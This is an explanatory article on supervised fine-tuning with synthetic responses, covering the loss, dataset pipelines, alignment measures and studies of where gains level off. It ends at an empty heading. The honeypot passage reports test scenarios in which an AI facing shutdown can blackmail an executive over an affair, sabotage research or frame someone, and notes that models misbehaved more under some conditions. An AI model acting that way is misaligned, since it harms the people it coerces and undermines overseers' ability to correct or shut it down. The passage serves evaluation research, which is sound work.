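# Supervised fine-tuning on synthetic completions and why its alignment gains level off

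## Supervised fine-tuning, synthetic responses and how alignment is measured

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) further trains a pretrained language model to reproduce example responses to given prompts. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. At first, people wrote most of the example responses, but now another language model usually writes them. Model-written responses are called synthetic completions, or synthetic responses.

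Alignment here means that a model behaves as its developers and users intend, including in situations they did not foresee. Training on synthetic responses tends to raise measured alignment quickly and cheaply. The gains then level off, sometimes after a few hundred examples and sometimes only after tens of thousands. Studies differ in what they plot on both axes of this curve, so it is hard to interpret without knowing what each axis represents.

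### From base model to assistant

A base model has been trained on large amounts of text to assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), but not to act as an assistant. A question typed into it is the start of a document, and the most likely continuation may be an answer or a list of further questions. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, gave OpenAI's original GPT-3 written instructions for 119 language tasks and mostly got irrelevant, repetitive text that ran on past where it should have ended. It scored 6.8 on ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer that runs from 0 to 100. After SFT on instructions and answers that GPT-3 itself had written, the same model scored 39.9.

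SFT is normally the first step of post-training, the training that follows pretraining. Lambert explains in *Lecture 2* of a course on post-training that developers first wrap each conversation in a chat template, which uses markers to separate the system prompt (background instructions from the developer), the user's messages and the assistant's responses. Preference training usually comes next. A person or a model compares two responses to the same prompt, and training makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains directly on these pairs, while other methods first train a reward model to score responses. Finally, in reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own responses, and training adjusts it according to a reward, which may come from a reward model or from a check on whether a mathematical answer is right. RL therefore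 trains the model on its own text, including its mistakes, whereas SFT uses text from another source.

The sequence of training stages has changed since 2022. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) starts with OpenAI's InstructGPT of that year, which went from SFT to a reward model to RL. The open Tülu 3 recipe of 2024 used SFT, then DPO, then RL on problems with checkable answers. In 2025, DeepSeek's R1 made large-scale RL the main stage, and the related experimental model R1-Zero skipped SFT. Several 2026 recipes train specialist models and merge their skills into one model. Nearly all of these pipelines still begin with SFT. Many specialised models stop there, but leading general assistants almost never do, so a result about SFT alone usually describes a partly trained model.

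### The loss

For a prompt $x$ and a target response made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, SFT adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to reduce

$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\log p_\theta(y_1 \mid x) \;-\; \log p_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \;-\; \dots \;-\; \log p_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1}).$$

Each term in the sum is the negative log-probability of one response token, given the prompt and the response tokens before it. Developers usually mask the prompt tokens out of the sum, so the model is trained to write responses rather than prompts.

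Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Tanzania and the target response is "It is Dodoma." Treat each word as one token and add the marker that ends the response. With invented probabilities, before and after some training, the sum looks like this (natural logarithms, rounded):

| Token | Probability before | Loss before | Probability after | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
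| is | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Dodoma | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| . | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| end marker | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| whole response | 0.007 | 4.93 | 0.48 | 0.74 |

"Dodoma" accounts for three fifths of the initial loss. It also has the largest gradient, because the gradient on a target token's raw score is proportional to one minus the token's probability. One minus the probability is 0.95 for "Dodoma" and 0.10 for the full stop. The end marker is also a target token, so a model whose responses used to run on too long learns when to end them.

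Nothing in the formula depends on whether the response is true or decent. Had the target been "It is Dar es Salaam", the same arithmetic would have raised the probability of a falsehood. What the loss does measure is distance from whoever wrote the responses. Lambert, in *Lecture 7*, derives this from a standard identity. If $q$ is the distribution of responses from the model that wrote the data and $p$ that of the model in training, the expected loss is

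$$H(q,p) = H(q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p).$$

The entropy $H(q)$ depends only on the writer, so training can reduce only the second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical.

### Making a synthetic dataset

In late 2022, Wang and colleagues showed that GPT-3, starting from 175 hand-written tasks, could write a usable training set of about 52,000 instructions. A few months later, *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) simplified the procedure, used OpenAI's stronger text-davinci-003 to write 52,000 examples, and trained Meta's small LLaMA 7B model on them. The project cost under $600, and many open recipes followed.

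The hand-written tasks are the seed prompts. Self-Instruct prompted GPT-3 to write new tasks by giving it eight examples, six written by people and two from its own earlier output, a mixture meant to promote variety. When the aim is good conduct more than general usefulness, the seeds can come from a description of that conduct. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) split the constitution, Anthropic's written statement of how its Claude models should behave, into sections. A model used these sections to invent scenarios in which a user wants help with a difficult, moderately high-stakes problem, such as arbitrating a copyright dispute over AI-generated content. Claude drafted the user's message, then reviewed and improved it.

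Next, a generating model, or teacher, writes a response to each prompt. The teacher need not be stronger than the student, and in Self-Instruct the two were the same model. The most capable candidate is also not always the best choice. Kutasov and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 rather than Claude Opus 4 because Opus 4 was more prone to the misbehaviour they were trying to remove.

At this stage developers often add temporary instructions. Kutasov and colleagues, for example, tried instructing the model to recognise "that humans should make final decisions on important matters". They deleted such instructions before training but kept the responses they had shaped, so the student learned to respond that way without being instructed to. They also tried the reverse, placing a system prompt that urged ruthlessness before well-behaved responses during training only, and this reduced misbehaviour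 more.

Critique and rewriting come after the first draft. In the Anthropic pipeline, Claude rereads the whole exchange alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrites the response to fit it. This step mattered most to the result. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) describes a loop used at the AI company Baseten, in which a model drafts an output, an evaluator grades it and explains what went wrong, and the model redrafts until the output passes. The same evaluator then scores the finished model. This keeps the data consistent, but it also means a high score shows that the model has learned the evaluator's standard, whether or not that standard is a good one.

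Filtering is meant to remove the remaining bad examples. Wang and colleagues used simple rules, discarding unusually long or short instructions and outputs that merely repeated the input. One of them then checked by hand a sample of 200 items that had passed the filter. 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the outputs were correct, and 54% of the items were valid in every part. GPT-3 still improved enormously when fine-tuned on this data. Later pipelines used a language model as the filter. Kutasov and colleagues used one to discard every transcript in which the assistant took an unethical shortcut.

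Duplicates can be removed during generation. Self-Instruct added a new instruction to the pool only if its ROUGE-L similarity to every existing instruction was below 0.7. This check compares only instructions, so two quite different questions can still produce nearly the same response and be counted as separate examples.

### Four measures that go by the name of alignment

The oldest and most common measure of alignment is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the model's response to a reference response. In blind comparisons judged by five of the students who built Alpaca, it won 90 against text-davinci-003's 89, a win rate of just over 50%. When the students tested Alpaca interactively, they also found that it fabricated often, and more than text-davinci-003 did. It claimed, for example, that Tanzania's capital is Dar es Salaam. The near-equal win rate therefore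 did not mean that the two models were equally truthful. Language models now do much of the judging, and Lambert notes that they tend to favour their own writing, which is a problem when the same model wrote the training data.

The refusal rate for harmful requests is the share of a fixed list of dangerous prompts that the model declines. A model that declines everything gets a perfect score, so evaluations also need to measure over-refusal, which is how often the model refuses harmless requests, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, because they resemble harmful ones.

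A honeypot evaluation is a fictional scenario that gives the model a chance to misbehave and records how often it does. Kutasov and colleagues averaged the rates from three. In the best known, an AI agent reading company email discovers that it is about to be shut down and that the man who could halt the shutdown is having an affair. The model can blackmail him or leave him alone. The other two offer the chance to sabotage research or to frame someone for a crime. The rates can change with details that shouldn't matter. In a version of the sabotage scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. If the training data contained close copies of a scenario, a low rate may show only that the model recognises it. A low rate is more informative on an out-of-distribution test, where the situations differ in kind from those in the training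 data.

Compliance with a written specification is harder to measure, because a model can recall a rule without following it. Kutasov and colleagues therefore tested factual recall of the constitution separately from open-ended questions about values. Across models trained on documents about the constitution, recall and open-ended scores rose together, and the blackmail score also improved. RL, however, improved recall without improving the open-ended scores. Wording also affected the answers, and even Claude Opus 4.5 responded differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked "what do you think".

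Task accuracy is different from all four. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained models on long worked reasoning and scored them on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. Their experiments are good evidence about how SFT behaves, but solving more problems does not in itself make a model less likely to blackmail someone.

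### Saturation and the horizontal axis

Saturation is the point after which doubling the training data changes the score by no more than the measurement noise. Doubling makes more sense than adding a fixed number of examples, because 1,000 more examples would triple a dataset of 500 but enlarge one of 50,000 by only 2%.

With 179 comparisons, as in the Alpaca test, chance alone can move a win rate by about 7 points either way, and the difference between two such win rates by about 10. If every doubling of a dataset really added 4 points, each step would look flat on a test of that size, although three doublings would add 12 points. Reducing the noise in the difference to 4 points takes roughly 1,200 comparisons per model. A small test can therefore produce an apparent plateau by itself. So can a test that leaves little room for improvement, such as one where the honeypot rate is already 1%.

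The point at which gains level off also depends on both the dataset and the test. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on subsets of their data and found that human ratings of its responses to everyday requests almost stopped improving after 16,000 instructions. On the 119 standard language tasks, the gains stopped after hundreds of instructions.

Training data is usually counted in examples, but examples vary widely in length. By Lambert's figures, Alpaca's 52,000 examples came to about 10 million tokens, or some 190 each, while OpenThoughts 3, a reasoning dataset from 2025, has 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens, or over 8,000 each. OpenThoughts 3 therefore has 23 times as many examples but about a thousand times as many tokens. O'Neill and colleagues held the number of examples fixed, training nine models on 5,000 examples from each of four customer datasets, and the number of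 response tokens per example still differed by a factor of 18 to 23. The choice of dataset explained 56 to 87% of the variation in final loss, while learning rate and batch size explained almost none. O'Neill and colleagues attribute the effect of dataset choice to token counts, though with only four datasets it is hard to separate length from subject matter.

Two of the studies seem to disagree about whether repeated passes through the data (epochs) help. Kopiczko and colleagues held the number of training updates at 51,200 and found that 400 examples repeated 128 times beat 51,200 examples seen once by 12 to 26 percentage points. O'Neill and colleagues found that fresh examples kept lowering the loss, but that beyond about two passes the loss on unseen data rose, judged quality did not improve and general instruction-following got worse. The difference in tasks probably accounts for much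 of the disagreement. In Kopiczko and colleagues' reasoning experiments, a large part of the benefit came from models learning to finish their attempts, since unfinished ones scored nothing. Models finished only 24% of their attempts after one pass, compared with 89% after 32. Loss on unseen data also rose with repetition in that study, even as accuracy improved. A graph of results against training updates would place 400 examples seen 128 times and 51,200 seen once at the same horizontal position.

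Comparing by cost gives yet another ordering. Alpaca's data cost less than $500, about a cent per example, and the training run cost less than $100. Human work is far more expensive. Lambert estimates $1 to $10 or more for one human preference judgement and under a cent for one from a model. The price of a synthetic example also depends on how it is made. In the Anthropic pipeline, each example takes four model calls to draft a prompt, revise it, write a response and rewrite that response. If each call costs about the same, 10,000 of these examples cost as much as 40,000 made with one call each, and a comparison at equal example counts leaves out this difference.

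## How alignment scores change as examples are added

The claim that about a thousand examples can align a model goes back to *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), an experiment at Meta that fine-tuned the base model LLaMA 65B on 1,000 prompts and responses, with no preference training or RL. Of the responses, 400 came from Stack Exchange, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The researchers wrote the other 200. Although *LIMA* made the small number famous, it did not test synthetic responses, because people had written most of its data.

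Crowd workers compared LIMA's responses with those of other models on 300 new prompts. They rated LIMA equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Anthropic's Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with text-davinci-003. These figures include ties, so the workers preferred GPT-4 outright 57% of the time. The results were surprising in the spring of 2023 for a model fine-tuned on only 1,000 examples. Zhou and colleagues took them as support for their superficial alignment hypothesis, that pretraining supplies nearly all of a model's knowledge and fine-tuning mostly teaches a format.

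The most direct comparison of dataset size is between LIMA, fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, and a version of LLaMA 65B fine-tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 synthetic examples. Human raters preferred LIMA. But LIMA's examples average about 750 tokens, several times the length of Alpaca's, so the gap in training tokens was much smaller than the gap in examples. LIMA's responses were also carefully selected, while a model wrote Alpaca's in bulk. The result shows that 1,000 good examples can beat 52,000 mediocre ones, but not whether another 1,000 good ones would have improved LIMA further.

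LIMA was also much weaker on safety than its win rates suggest. Thirteen of its training examples showed a full or partial refusal. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. When a user proposed slipping something into a neighbour's dog's food, LIMA recommended a drug and explained how to give it.

### More of the same, or something new

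Zhou and colleagues tested the effect of quantity directly by training the smaller LLaMA 7B on increasingly large samples of filtered Stack Exchange answers, up to a 16-fold increase. GPT-3.5 Turbo graded the helpfulness of the responses from 1 to 6, and the grades did not improve as the samples grew.

The curve is flat from its first point, so it doesn't show how many examples the model needed to reach the plateau. It also doesn't establish that 1,000 examples are enough. At this model size, training was more stable with at least 2,000 examples, and the flat stretch probably lies above that number. The researchers did train the 65B model on 1,000 examples, but it has no curve because they used only one dataset size, apart from later adding 30 examples.

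Two other experiments on the 7B model kept the number of examples at 2,000 and changed their content. Removing the quality filters from the Stack Exchange data lowered the score by half a point on the six-point scale. Replacing the Stack Exchange data with wikiHow articles, which are well written but all answer "how to" questions, also lowered the score significantly. Both changes affected the score more than a 16-fold increase in the number of examples did. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the two sites differ in other ways, so reduced variety may not be the only reason for the drop with wikiHow.

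LIMA's original 1,000 training examples contained no conversations longer than one exchange, and the model failed on 15 of 42 turns in live chats. After training with 30 multi-turn dialogues added to the data, it failed on 1 of 46, and the share of excellent turns rose from 45% to 76%. A 3% increase in the dataset had this effect because the new examples showed multi-turn conversation, which the original ones lacked. The finding that more data doesn't help therefore applies to more data of the same kind.

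### A sweep priced in dollars

A much more recent experiment uses synthetic data and covers a wide range of dataset sizes. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) asked whether a fixed budget is better spent on human or synthetic examples. They trained three base models (Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B) on two tasks, helpful conversation and summarising Reddit posts.

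To make the synthetic data, an 8B model wrote conversations and posts as randomly drawn personas, then wrote two candidate responses to each. Qwen-3-32B compared the two candidates 32 times in shuffled order, and the majority vote decided the winner. Each base model was trained with SFT on the winning responses, then with DPO on the pairs. Another model, gpt-oss-20b, compared the finished model's responses with reference responses on 2,048 held-out prompts. Every configuration was run twice, with different random seeds.

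They report their results by cost. A synthetic pair cost $0.0102 for helpfulness and $0.0194 for summarisation, and they put a human-labelled pair at $1.30. In examples, the budgets come to roughly the following:

| Budget | Synthetic pairs, helpfulness | Synthetic pairs, summarisation | Human pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 9,800 | 5,150 | 76 |
| $200 | 19,600 | 10,300 | 153 |
| $300 | 29,400 | 15,500 | 230 |
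| $400 | 39,200 | 20,600 | 307 |
| $1,000 | 98,000 | 51,500 | 769 |
| $13,000 | not tested | not tested | 10,000 |

With synthetic data, helpfulness win rates rose quickly and then stopped rising. Most of the improvement came from the first few hundred dollars of data, or 20,000 to 40,000 pairs. Beyond that, Llama and Qwen stayed level, while Olmo's win rate dropped from 0.876 to 0.794 at the $1,000 tier. With 2,048 comparisons per model, chance would rarely move the difference between two such scores by more than about 2 points, so Olmo's 8-point drop is real. On summarisation, most of the gain came by $100, or 5,150 pairs, after which scores levelled off or fell slightly.

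The experiment didn't test training sets as small as 500 or 3,000 synthetic pairs, which limits what these curves can show about the bend. The summarisation curve probably bends somewhere below 5,150 pairs, and much of the bend in the helpfulness curve may occur before 9,800. The data are compatible with a plateau at a few thousand pairs, but they don't demonstrate one.

The dollar figures also overstate the cost of SFT data, because they include judging that SFT doesn't need. Of the $1,068 spent on the helpfulness dataset, $1,053 went on the 32-fold judging and less than $16 on writing the conversations. At the cost of the writing alone, $100 would have bought well over half a million examples, although without selecting the better response. Applying the finding that gains stop at a few hundred dollars to SFT would therefore be wrong by a large factor.

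### Human data, mixtures and a warning sign

Human data gave different results at the same prices. Models trained on HelpSteer3, a dataset in which human annotators compare assistant responses, scored close to the untrained baseline with up to $1,000 of data. With $13,000 of data, Llama and Qwen scored higher than their best synthetic results, but Olmo did not. On summarisation, all three models still scored lower with $13,000 of human data than with synthetic data.

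Price explains much of why models seem to learn more slowly from human data. At $1,000 the human dataset has 769 pairs, and every synthetic run was much larger. The cheapest synthetic helpfulness run and the most expensive human one used almost the same number of pairs, 9,800 and 10,000. Below that size, the helpfulness curves don't overlap, so they can't show which kind of data improves scores more per example.

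Banerjee and colleagues tested intermediate dataset sizes for one of the human-data curves, Qwen on summarisation, where the model scored 0.41 before fine-tuning. Training on 230 human pairs halved the score to 0.20. It recovered to 0.42 at 6,000 pairs and reached 0.53 at 12,000. They suggest that a small dataset damages a skill the base model already has before there is enough data to improve it. The other two base models could hardly summarise, so there was little skill to damage. Each doubling from 3,000 to 12,000 pairs raised Qwen's score by 0.11, so it was far from levelling off at the sizes where LIMA's curve was flat.

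The source of the human data also mattered. Training on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which infers preferences from Reddit scores, left every model less helpful than its untrained baseline. Restricting the topics and keeping only pairs with clearly different scores did not fix the problem. This fits LIMA's quality experiment, in which models trained on unfiltered forum answers did worse than those trained on filtered ones.

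Across nearly all models and tasks, mixing human and synthetic data gave a lower average score than the better of the two sources alone, even though human data keeps improving scores and synthetic data starts strongly. Banerjee and colleagues spent 95% to 99% of a fixed $13,000 budget on human pairs and the rest on synthetic ones. Because synthetic pairs are cheap, even the 99% split for summarisation contains about 6,700 of them alongside 9,900 human pairs. Llama scored between 0.52 and 0.56 on every mixture, compared with 0.59 for human data alone and 0.72 for the best synthetic run. The models had plenty of examples, but the examples pulled them towards two different styles of response, which may be why adding more of them hurt.

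The share of responses that end mid-sentence was also an easily measured warning sign in the experiment. When Olmo's helpfulness win rate fell at the largest tier, this share rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. Llama's summarisation score declined steadily as its share rose from 1.6% to 8.1%. Wherever the win rate moved by more than a point, the share of unfinished responses moved in the opposite direction. If unfinished responses usually lose their comparisons, the 12-point increase in their share could account for Olmo's entire 8-point fall, which might then reflect this specific fault rather than a general loss of quality.

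A developer can measure this share at every checkpoint, because doing so requires only a fixed set of prompts and no judge. If the share rises sharply, the developer has reason to run a full evaluation, though a model can still be unsafe when the share stays flat. The measure is also misleading when the training responses leave off the final full stop, as many of the human-written Reddit summaries do.

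### How far the plateau can be trusted

All the synthetic data in this experiment came from one 8B model, so the results can't show whether that model's quality determined where scores leveled off. Banerjee and colleagues suspect that it did, and that a stronger model might raise the plateau or reach the same level at a different cost.

The training method is a smaller worry. They used LoRA, which freezes the model's original weights and trains a small set of added ones, and so few trainable weights may run out of capacity. Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, trained more than 1,000 models by SFT alone, some with LoRA and some by updating every weight. The two methods gave similar models, though full training did better on hard mathematics and LoRA slightly better on open-ended questions. However, most of those runs used only 1,000 examples,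 so they don't rule out a capacity limit at 98,000.

The AI judge is harder to rule out as a cause of the flat curves. Two of the researchers checked it by labelling 50 comparisons per task. On helpfulness, they agreed with each other 80% of the time, and the judge agreed with them 72% and 76% of the time. On summarisation, they agreed with each other only 60% of the time, where chance would give about 50%. With agreement that low, a flat curve may partly mean that the remaining differences between summaries are too small to detect. The helpfulness scores are limited in a different way, because a model that already beats the reference response 88% of the time has little room to improve. Llama and Qwen did have some room, since human data eventually took them above their synthetic peaks.

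The most serious problem for a reader interested in SFT is that every budget covers data for both SFT and DPO, so either stage could be responsible when the curve flattens. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025), an earlier study from the same university, separated the two stages by dividing budgets of up to 20,000 examples between SFT and preference training in different proportions. The tasks were summarisation, helpfulness, instruction following and grade-school mathematics.

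Below 1,000 examples, using all of them for SFT worked best. Above that, using a larger share for preference pairs gave better results. On three of the tasks, 5,000 examples with a quarter used for SFT (1,250) did as well as 20,000 with three quarters used for SFT (15,000). The larger dataset's extra 13,750 SFT examples and 1,250 preference pairs therefore did not improve results. SFT had become a poor use of additional examples, even though scores from SFT alone kept rising with more data on all four tasks.

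### Sweeps of SFT alone

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 omit preference training and vary only the amount of SFT data. Harada and colleagues compared 1,000 examples with 20,000 for three base models, using datasets that included the synthetic Alpaca and UltraChat collections. The larger datasets gave no consistent advantage in accuracy. The comparison can't show what happened between those two sizes. Also, 10 of the 12 benchmarks test mathematics, code or knowledge rather than the quality of chat responses.

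In the same study, with about 1,000 examples from each source, LIMA's curated data produced smaller gains than Alpaca's or UltraChat's synthetic data, the reverse of what crowd workers had found at 65B. The change of benchmark may explain part of the reversal. The equal sample sizes may also contribute, since the 2023 comparison used all 52,000 of Alpaca's examples. LIMA's advantage over synthetic data does not hold for every base model and test.

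*PiKa* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2025) offers a cleaner test on chat. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on up to 30,000 expert-level prompts and responses, all written by GPT-4o. They then measured its win rate against GPT-4-Turbo on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2, correcting for AI judges' bias toward longer responses. The win rate was 31.0% with 10,000 training examples and 32.8% with all 30,000. These results are nearly the same, given a standard error of about 1.5 points. On Arena-Hard, which has more difficult questions, the best score still came at 30,000.

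*From Real to Synthetic* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) appears to contradict this. Zhu and colleagues generated a million prompts from web documents and trained Llama-3-8B on subsets from 100,000 upwards. They report that its AlpacaEval score kept improving up to a million examples, from 15.6 to about 19. They also describe the trend as positive in a similar run with Qwen2.5-7B, but its uncorrected win rate barely changed, from 16.03 at 100,000 examples to 16.04 at 400,000.

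Expressing the gains per doubling of the dataset removes much of the disagreement. The table uses the length-corrected win rate. Magpie-Pro is an older synthetic dataset that Yin and colleagues trained on for comparison.

| Training data and base model | Number of examples | Win rate (%) | Gain per doubling (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PiKa, Llama-3-8B | 10,000 to 30,000 | 31.0 to 32.8 | 1.1 |
| Magpie-Pro, Llama-3-8B | 10,000 to 300,000 | 15.4 to 24.1 | 1.8 |
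| Zhu and colleagues' data, Qwen2.5-7B | 100,000 to 400,000 | 17.3 to 18.2 | 0.5 |

The million-example run with Llama gained about 1 point per doubling. The standard error of a single score in these experiments is between 1 and 1.5 points, so no single doubling in the table would be distinguishable from noise. By the definition of saturation used here, all of these models had saturated. Yet Magpie-Pro's gains add up to almost 9 points over five doublings, which is far too much to be chance. Adding more examples is an inefficient way to improve, though. PiKa's first 10,000 examples, which are much harder, beat Magpie-Pro's full 300,000 by 7 points.

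At the low end, performance peaked at around 300 examples in *SFT-TA* (Yi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), which fine-tuned GPT-4o to identify themes in interviews with the parents of children with a heart condition. The 300 examples were 30 paraphrases of each of ten themes, and the score measured similarity to a list of twelve themes that included those ten. A model can learn ten answers quickly, so the early peak is unsurprising and is weak evidence about broader alignment.

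In other sweeps, scores level off much later, or not at all within the range tested. *TableDreamer* (2025) found that going from 27,000 synthetic examples to 52,000 improved scores on questions about tables far less than the first 27,000 had. In *DS²-Instruct* (2026), scores on specialised subjects were still rising at 6,000 examples, and in *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), scores were still rising at 9,625. These tests measure skills and knowledge more than conduct, so their scores may well follow a different pattern from chat win rates. *Aligning Large Language Models via Fully Self-Synthetic Data* (2025) found a sharper plateau, with the win rate of Google's Gemma-2-9B-it rising from 39% to 74% with 10,000 examples and then settling at around 72%. That model was already a trained assistant, so the result isn't a clean measure of what SFT does to a base model.

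*Optimsyn* (2026) provides the best evidence that gains don't level off at the same number of examples in every setup, because it varied the size of the base model. An 8B model improved up to about 25,000 to 30,000 synthetic examples on most benchmarks, then stayed flat or got slightly worse at 40,000. A 14B model was still improving at 40,000 on four tests of general and medical knowledge, although it peaked earlier on a test of health conversations. The saturation point therefore depended on both the size of the model and the choice of test. "A few thousand examples" describes what some researchers saw with particular models, datasets and judges, so a developer with a different setup has to measure the curve again, starting with datasets small enough to show where the gains begin to level off.

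## Why a small dataset can change behaviour so much

LIMA turned a base model into a passable assistant with 1,000 examples, a tiny fraction of the text used in pretraining. The usual explanation is the superficial alignment hypothesis of Zhou and colleagues, which holds that a model acquires almost all its abilities in pretraining. On this view, the base model can already write helpful answers, as well as forum rants and advertising copy, and fine-tuning teaches it which style to use with users. Zhou and colleagues inferred that if fine-tuning mostly selects a style, a rather small set of examples should be enough.

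The success of small datasets fits the hypothesis but doesn't prove it, since a model might also learn something new from a few examples. Comparing models token by token gives more direct evidence. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) summarises a 2023 comparison by Lin and colleagues as showing that pretrained and post-trained models behave almost identically when generating text, with most of the differences in stylistic tokens such as discourse markers. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites further work in which the changes concentrate in the first tokens of a response. Each token depends on the ones before it, so a different opening can redirect everything that follows. A base model that has written "Here is a simple recipe for" will probably go on to give a recipe without further training.

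### Counting the missing information in bits

Words like "knowledge" and "format" are vague, and some critics read the hypothesis as predicting that a few examples should bring a model to its best possible score. On many tasks they don't. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced the vague words with a program length. A task $T$ consists of possible inputs, a probability for each, and a rule for scoring answers. Its complexity at score $\delta$ is the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches that score:

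$$C(T_\delta) = \min_P \{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P) \ge \delta\}.$$

The program has to contain everything it uses. One that solves 90% of school mathematics problems would need some way of handling written English as well as arithmetic, so it would presumably be very long. If the program can also use a model's weights $\theta$ without counting their length, the complexity becomes

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\},$$

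where $P_\theta$ is the program running with those weights as an extra input. When the weights already hold nearly everything the task needs, the program has little to add. In these terms, the hypothesis is that many useful tasks have a large $C(T_\delta)$ but a small $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$, even at a high score. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found no principled cut-off for "small" or "high", so they plotted the trade-off between length and score.

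No algorithm can find the shortest program in general, so the researchers built many short ones. The length of each, counting the Python script and any data or weights stored in it, is an upper bound on the length of the shortest. Some programs contained a prompt with a few worked examples and left the model's weights unchanged. Others contained training examples and fine-tuned the model on them, or stored an already trained LoRA adapter.

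Programs that held training examples used the model itself to compress them. A token with probability $p$ then takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is its SFT loss in different units. The worked example from the first section, "It is Dodoma.", would take about 7 bits before training and 1 bit afterwards. Text that the model already predicts well adds almost nothing to the program's length.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested SmolLM3 3B, Olmo3 7B and Olmo3 32B on school mathematics, English-to-French translation and instruction following. Without adaptation, the pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised Olmo3 32B to 72.2%. A program about 275 times as long, at about 151 kilobytes, raised it to 78.4%, a further gain of less than 1 point per doubling in length. Even their largest programs scored little higher.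 On translation, a program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo3 7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations.

At the shortest lengths, the best programs were mostly prompts, so the 545-byte result shows how little information the model was missing, but not that SFT on so little data would work as well. Fine-tuning on a sample of examples did best at medium lengths. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* limited the number of trainable parameters instead. Training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it.

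Pretrained models needed much longer programs to reach their best scores. Olmo3 7B needed 5 million bits (625 kilobytes) on mathematics and 25 million (about 3 megabytes) on instruction following. SmolLM3's mathematics score levelled off only at 50 billion bits (about 6 gigabytes), roughly the space needed to store all three billion of its weights. After post-training, the top scores were higher, and programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference. Some of that change may have occurred because both models' post-training had included the training data for these two tasks. Pretraining was still essential, because no program got a randomly initialised Olmo3 7B above 1.1% on mathematics, compared with 67.6% for the pretrained version.

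Whether adaptation looks superficial therefore depends on the target score. A program of less than a kilobyte may be enough to reach a respectable score, while gaining the last few points may take megabytes or more. These lengths are upper bounds, so shorter programs may exist. The tasks measure skill and obedience to instructions, so applying the result to honesty or restraint is an extrapolation. Vergara-Browne and colleagues deliberately describe models as "adapted" to a task rather than "aligned".

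### Choosing one manner out of a thousand

One training example can settle which kind of response is wanted across many questions. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* with the question "What is 2 + 2?", to which correct responses include "4", "A simple addition problem" and "2 × 2". If a learner starts with $m$ equally likely rules and an example fits only one of them, that example removes all $\log_2 m$ bits of uncertainty about the rule, even if the response is a single character.

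A single real example rarely settles which manner of writing is wanted. Suppose a base model can write in 1,000 equally likely manners, so the odds of the wanted one start at 1 to 999. If each training example is twice as likely under the wanted manner as under any other, then by Bayes' rule each example doubles the odds, and after $n$ examples they are $2^n$ to 999.

| Examples | Odds for the wanted manner | Probability | Gain from the next example (points) |
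|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 999 | 0.1% | 0.1 |
| 5 | 1 to 31 | 3.1% | 2.9 |
| 10 | about even | 50.6% | 16.6 |
| 15 | 33 to 1 | 97.0% | 1.5 |
| 20 | 1,050 to 1 | 99.9% | 0.05 |
| 30 | over a million to 1 | 99.9999% | under 0.0001 |

Ten examples bring the odds to about even, and twenty bring them to about 1,000 to 1. Later examples change almost nothing, so no practical test could distinguish a model trained on 30 examples from one trained on 10,000.

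The curve bends later if each example provides less evidence. If each example multiplies the odds by 1.1 instead of 2, the odds become even after about 73 examples and reach 1,000 to 1 after about 145. With a factor of 1.01, this takes about 700 and 1,400 examples. A paraphrase of an earlier example adds hardly any evidence, so its factor is close to 1. This may partly explain why measured curves bend at such different dataset sizes, although differences between tests also matter.

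Learning 1,000 separate facts takes far more examples than selecting one of 1,000 manners, which took ten to twenty. If each example shows one of the facts at random, Donoway and colleagues' formula gives an average of about 7,500 examples before every fact has appeared. Mistakes of format can therefore disappear long before mistakes of reasoning or knowledge.

### Why the gradients shrink

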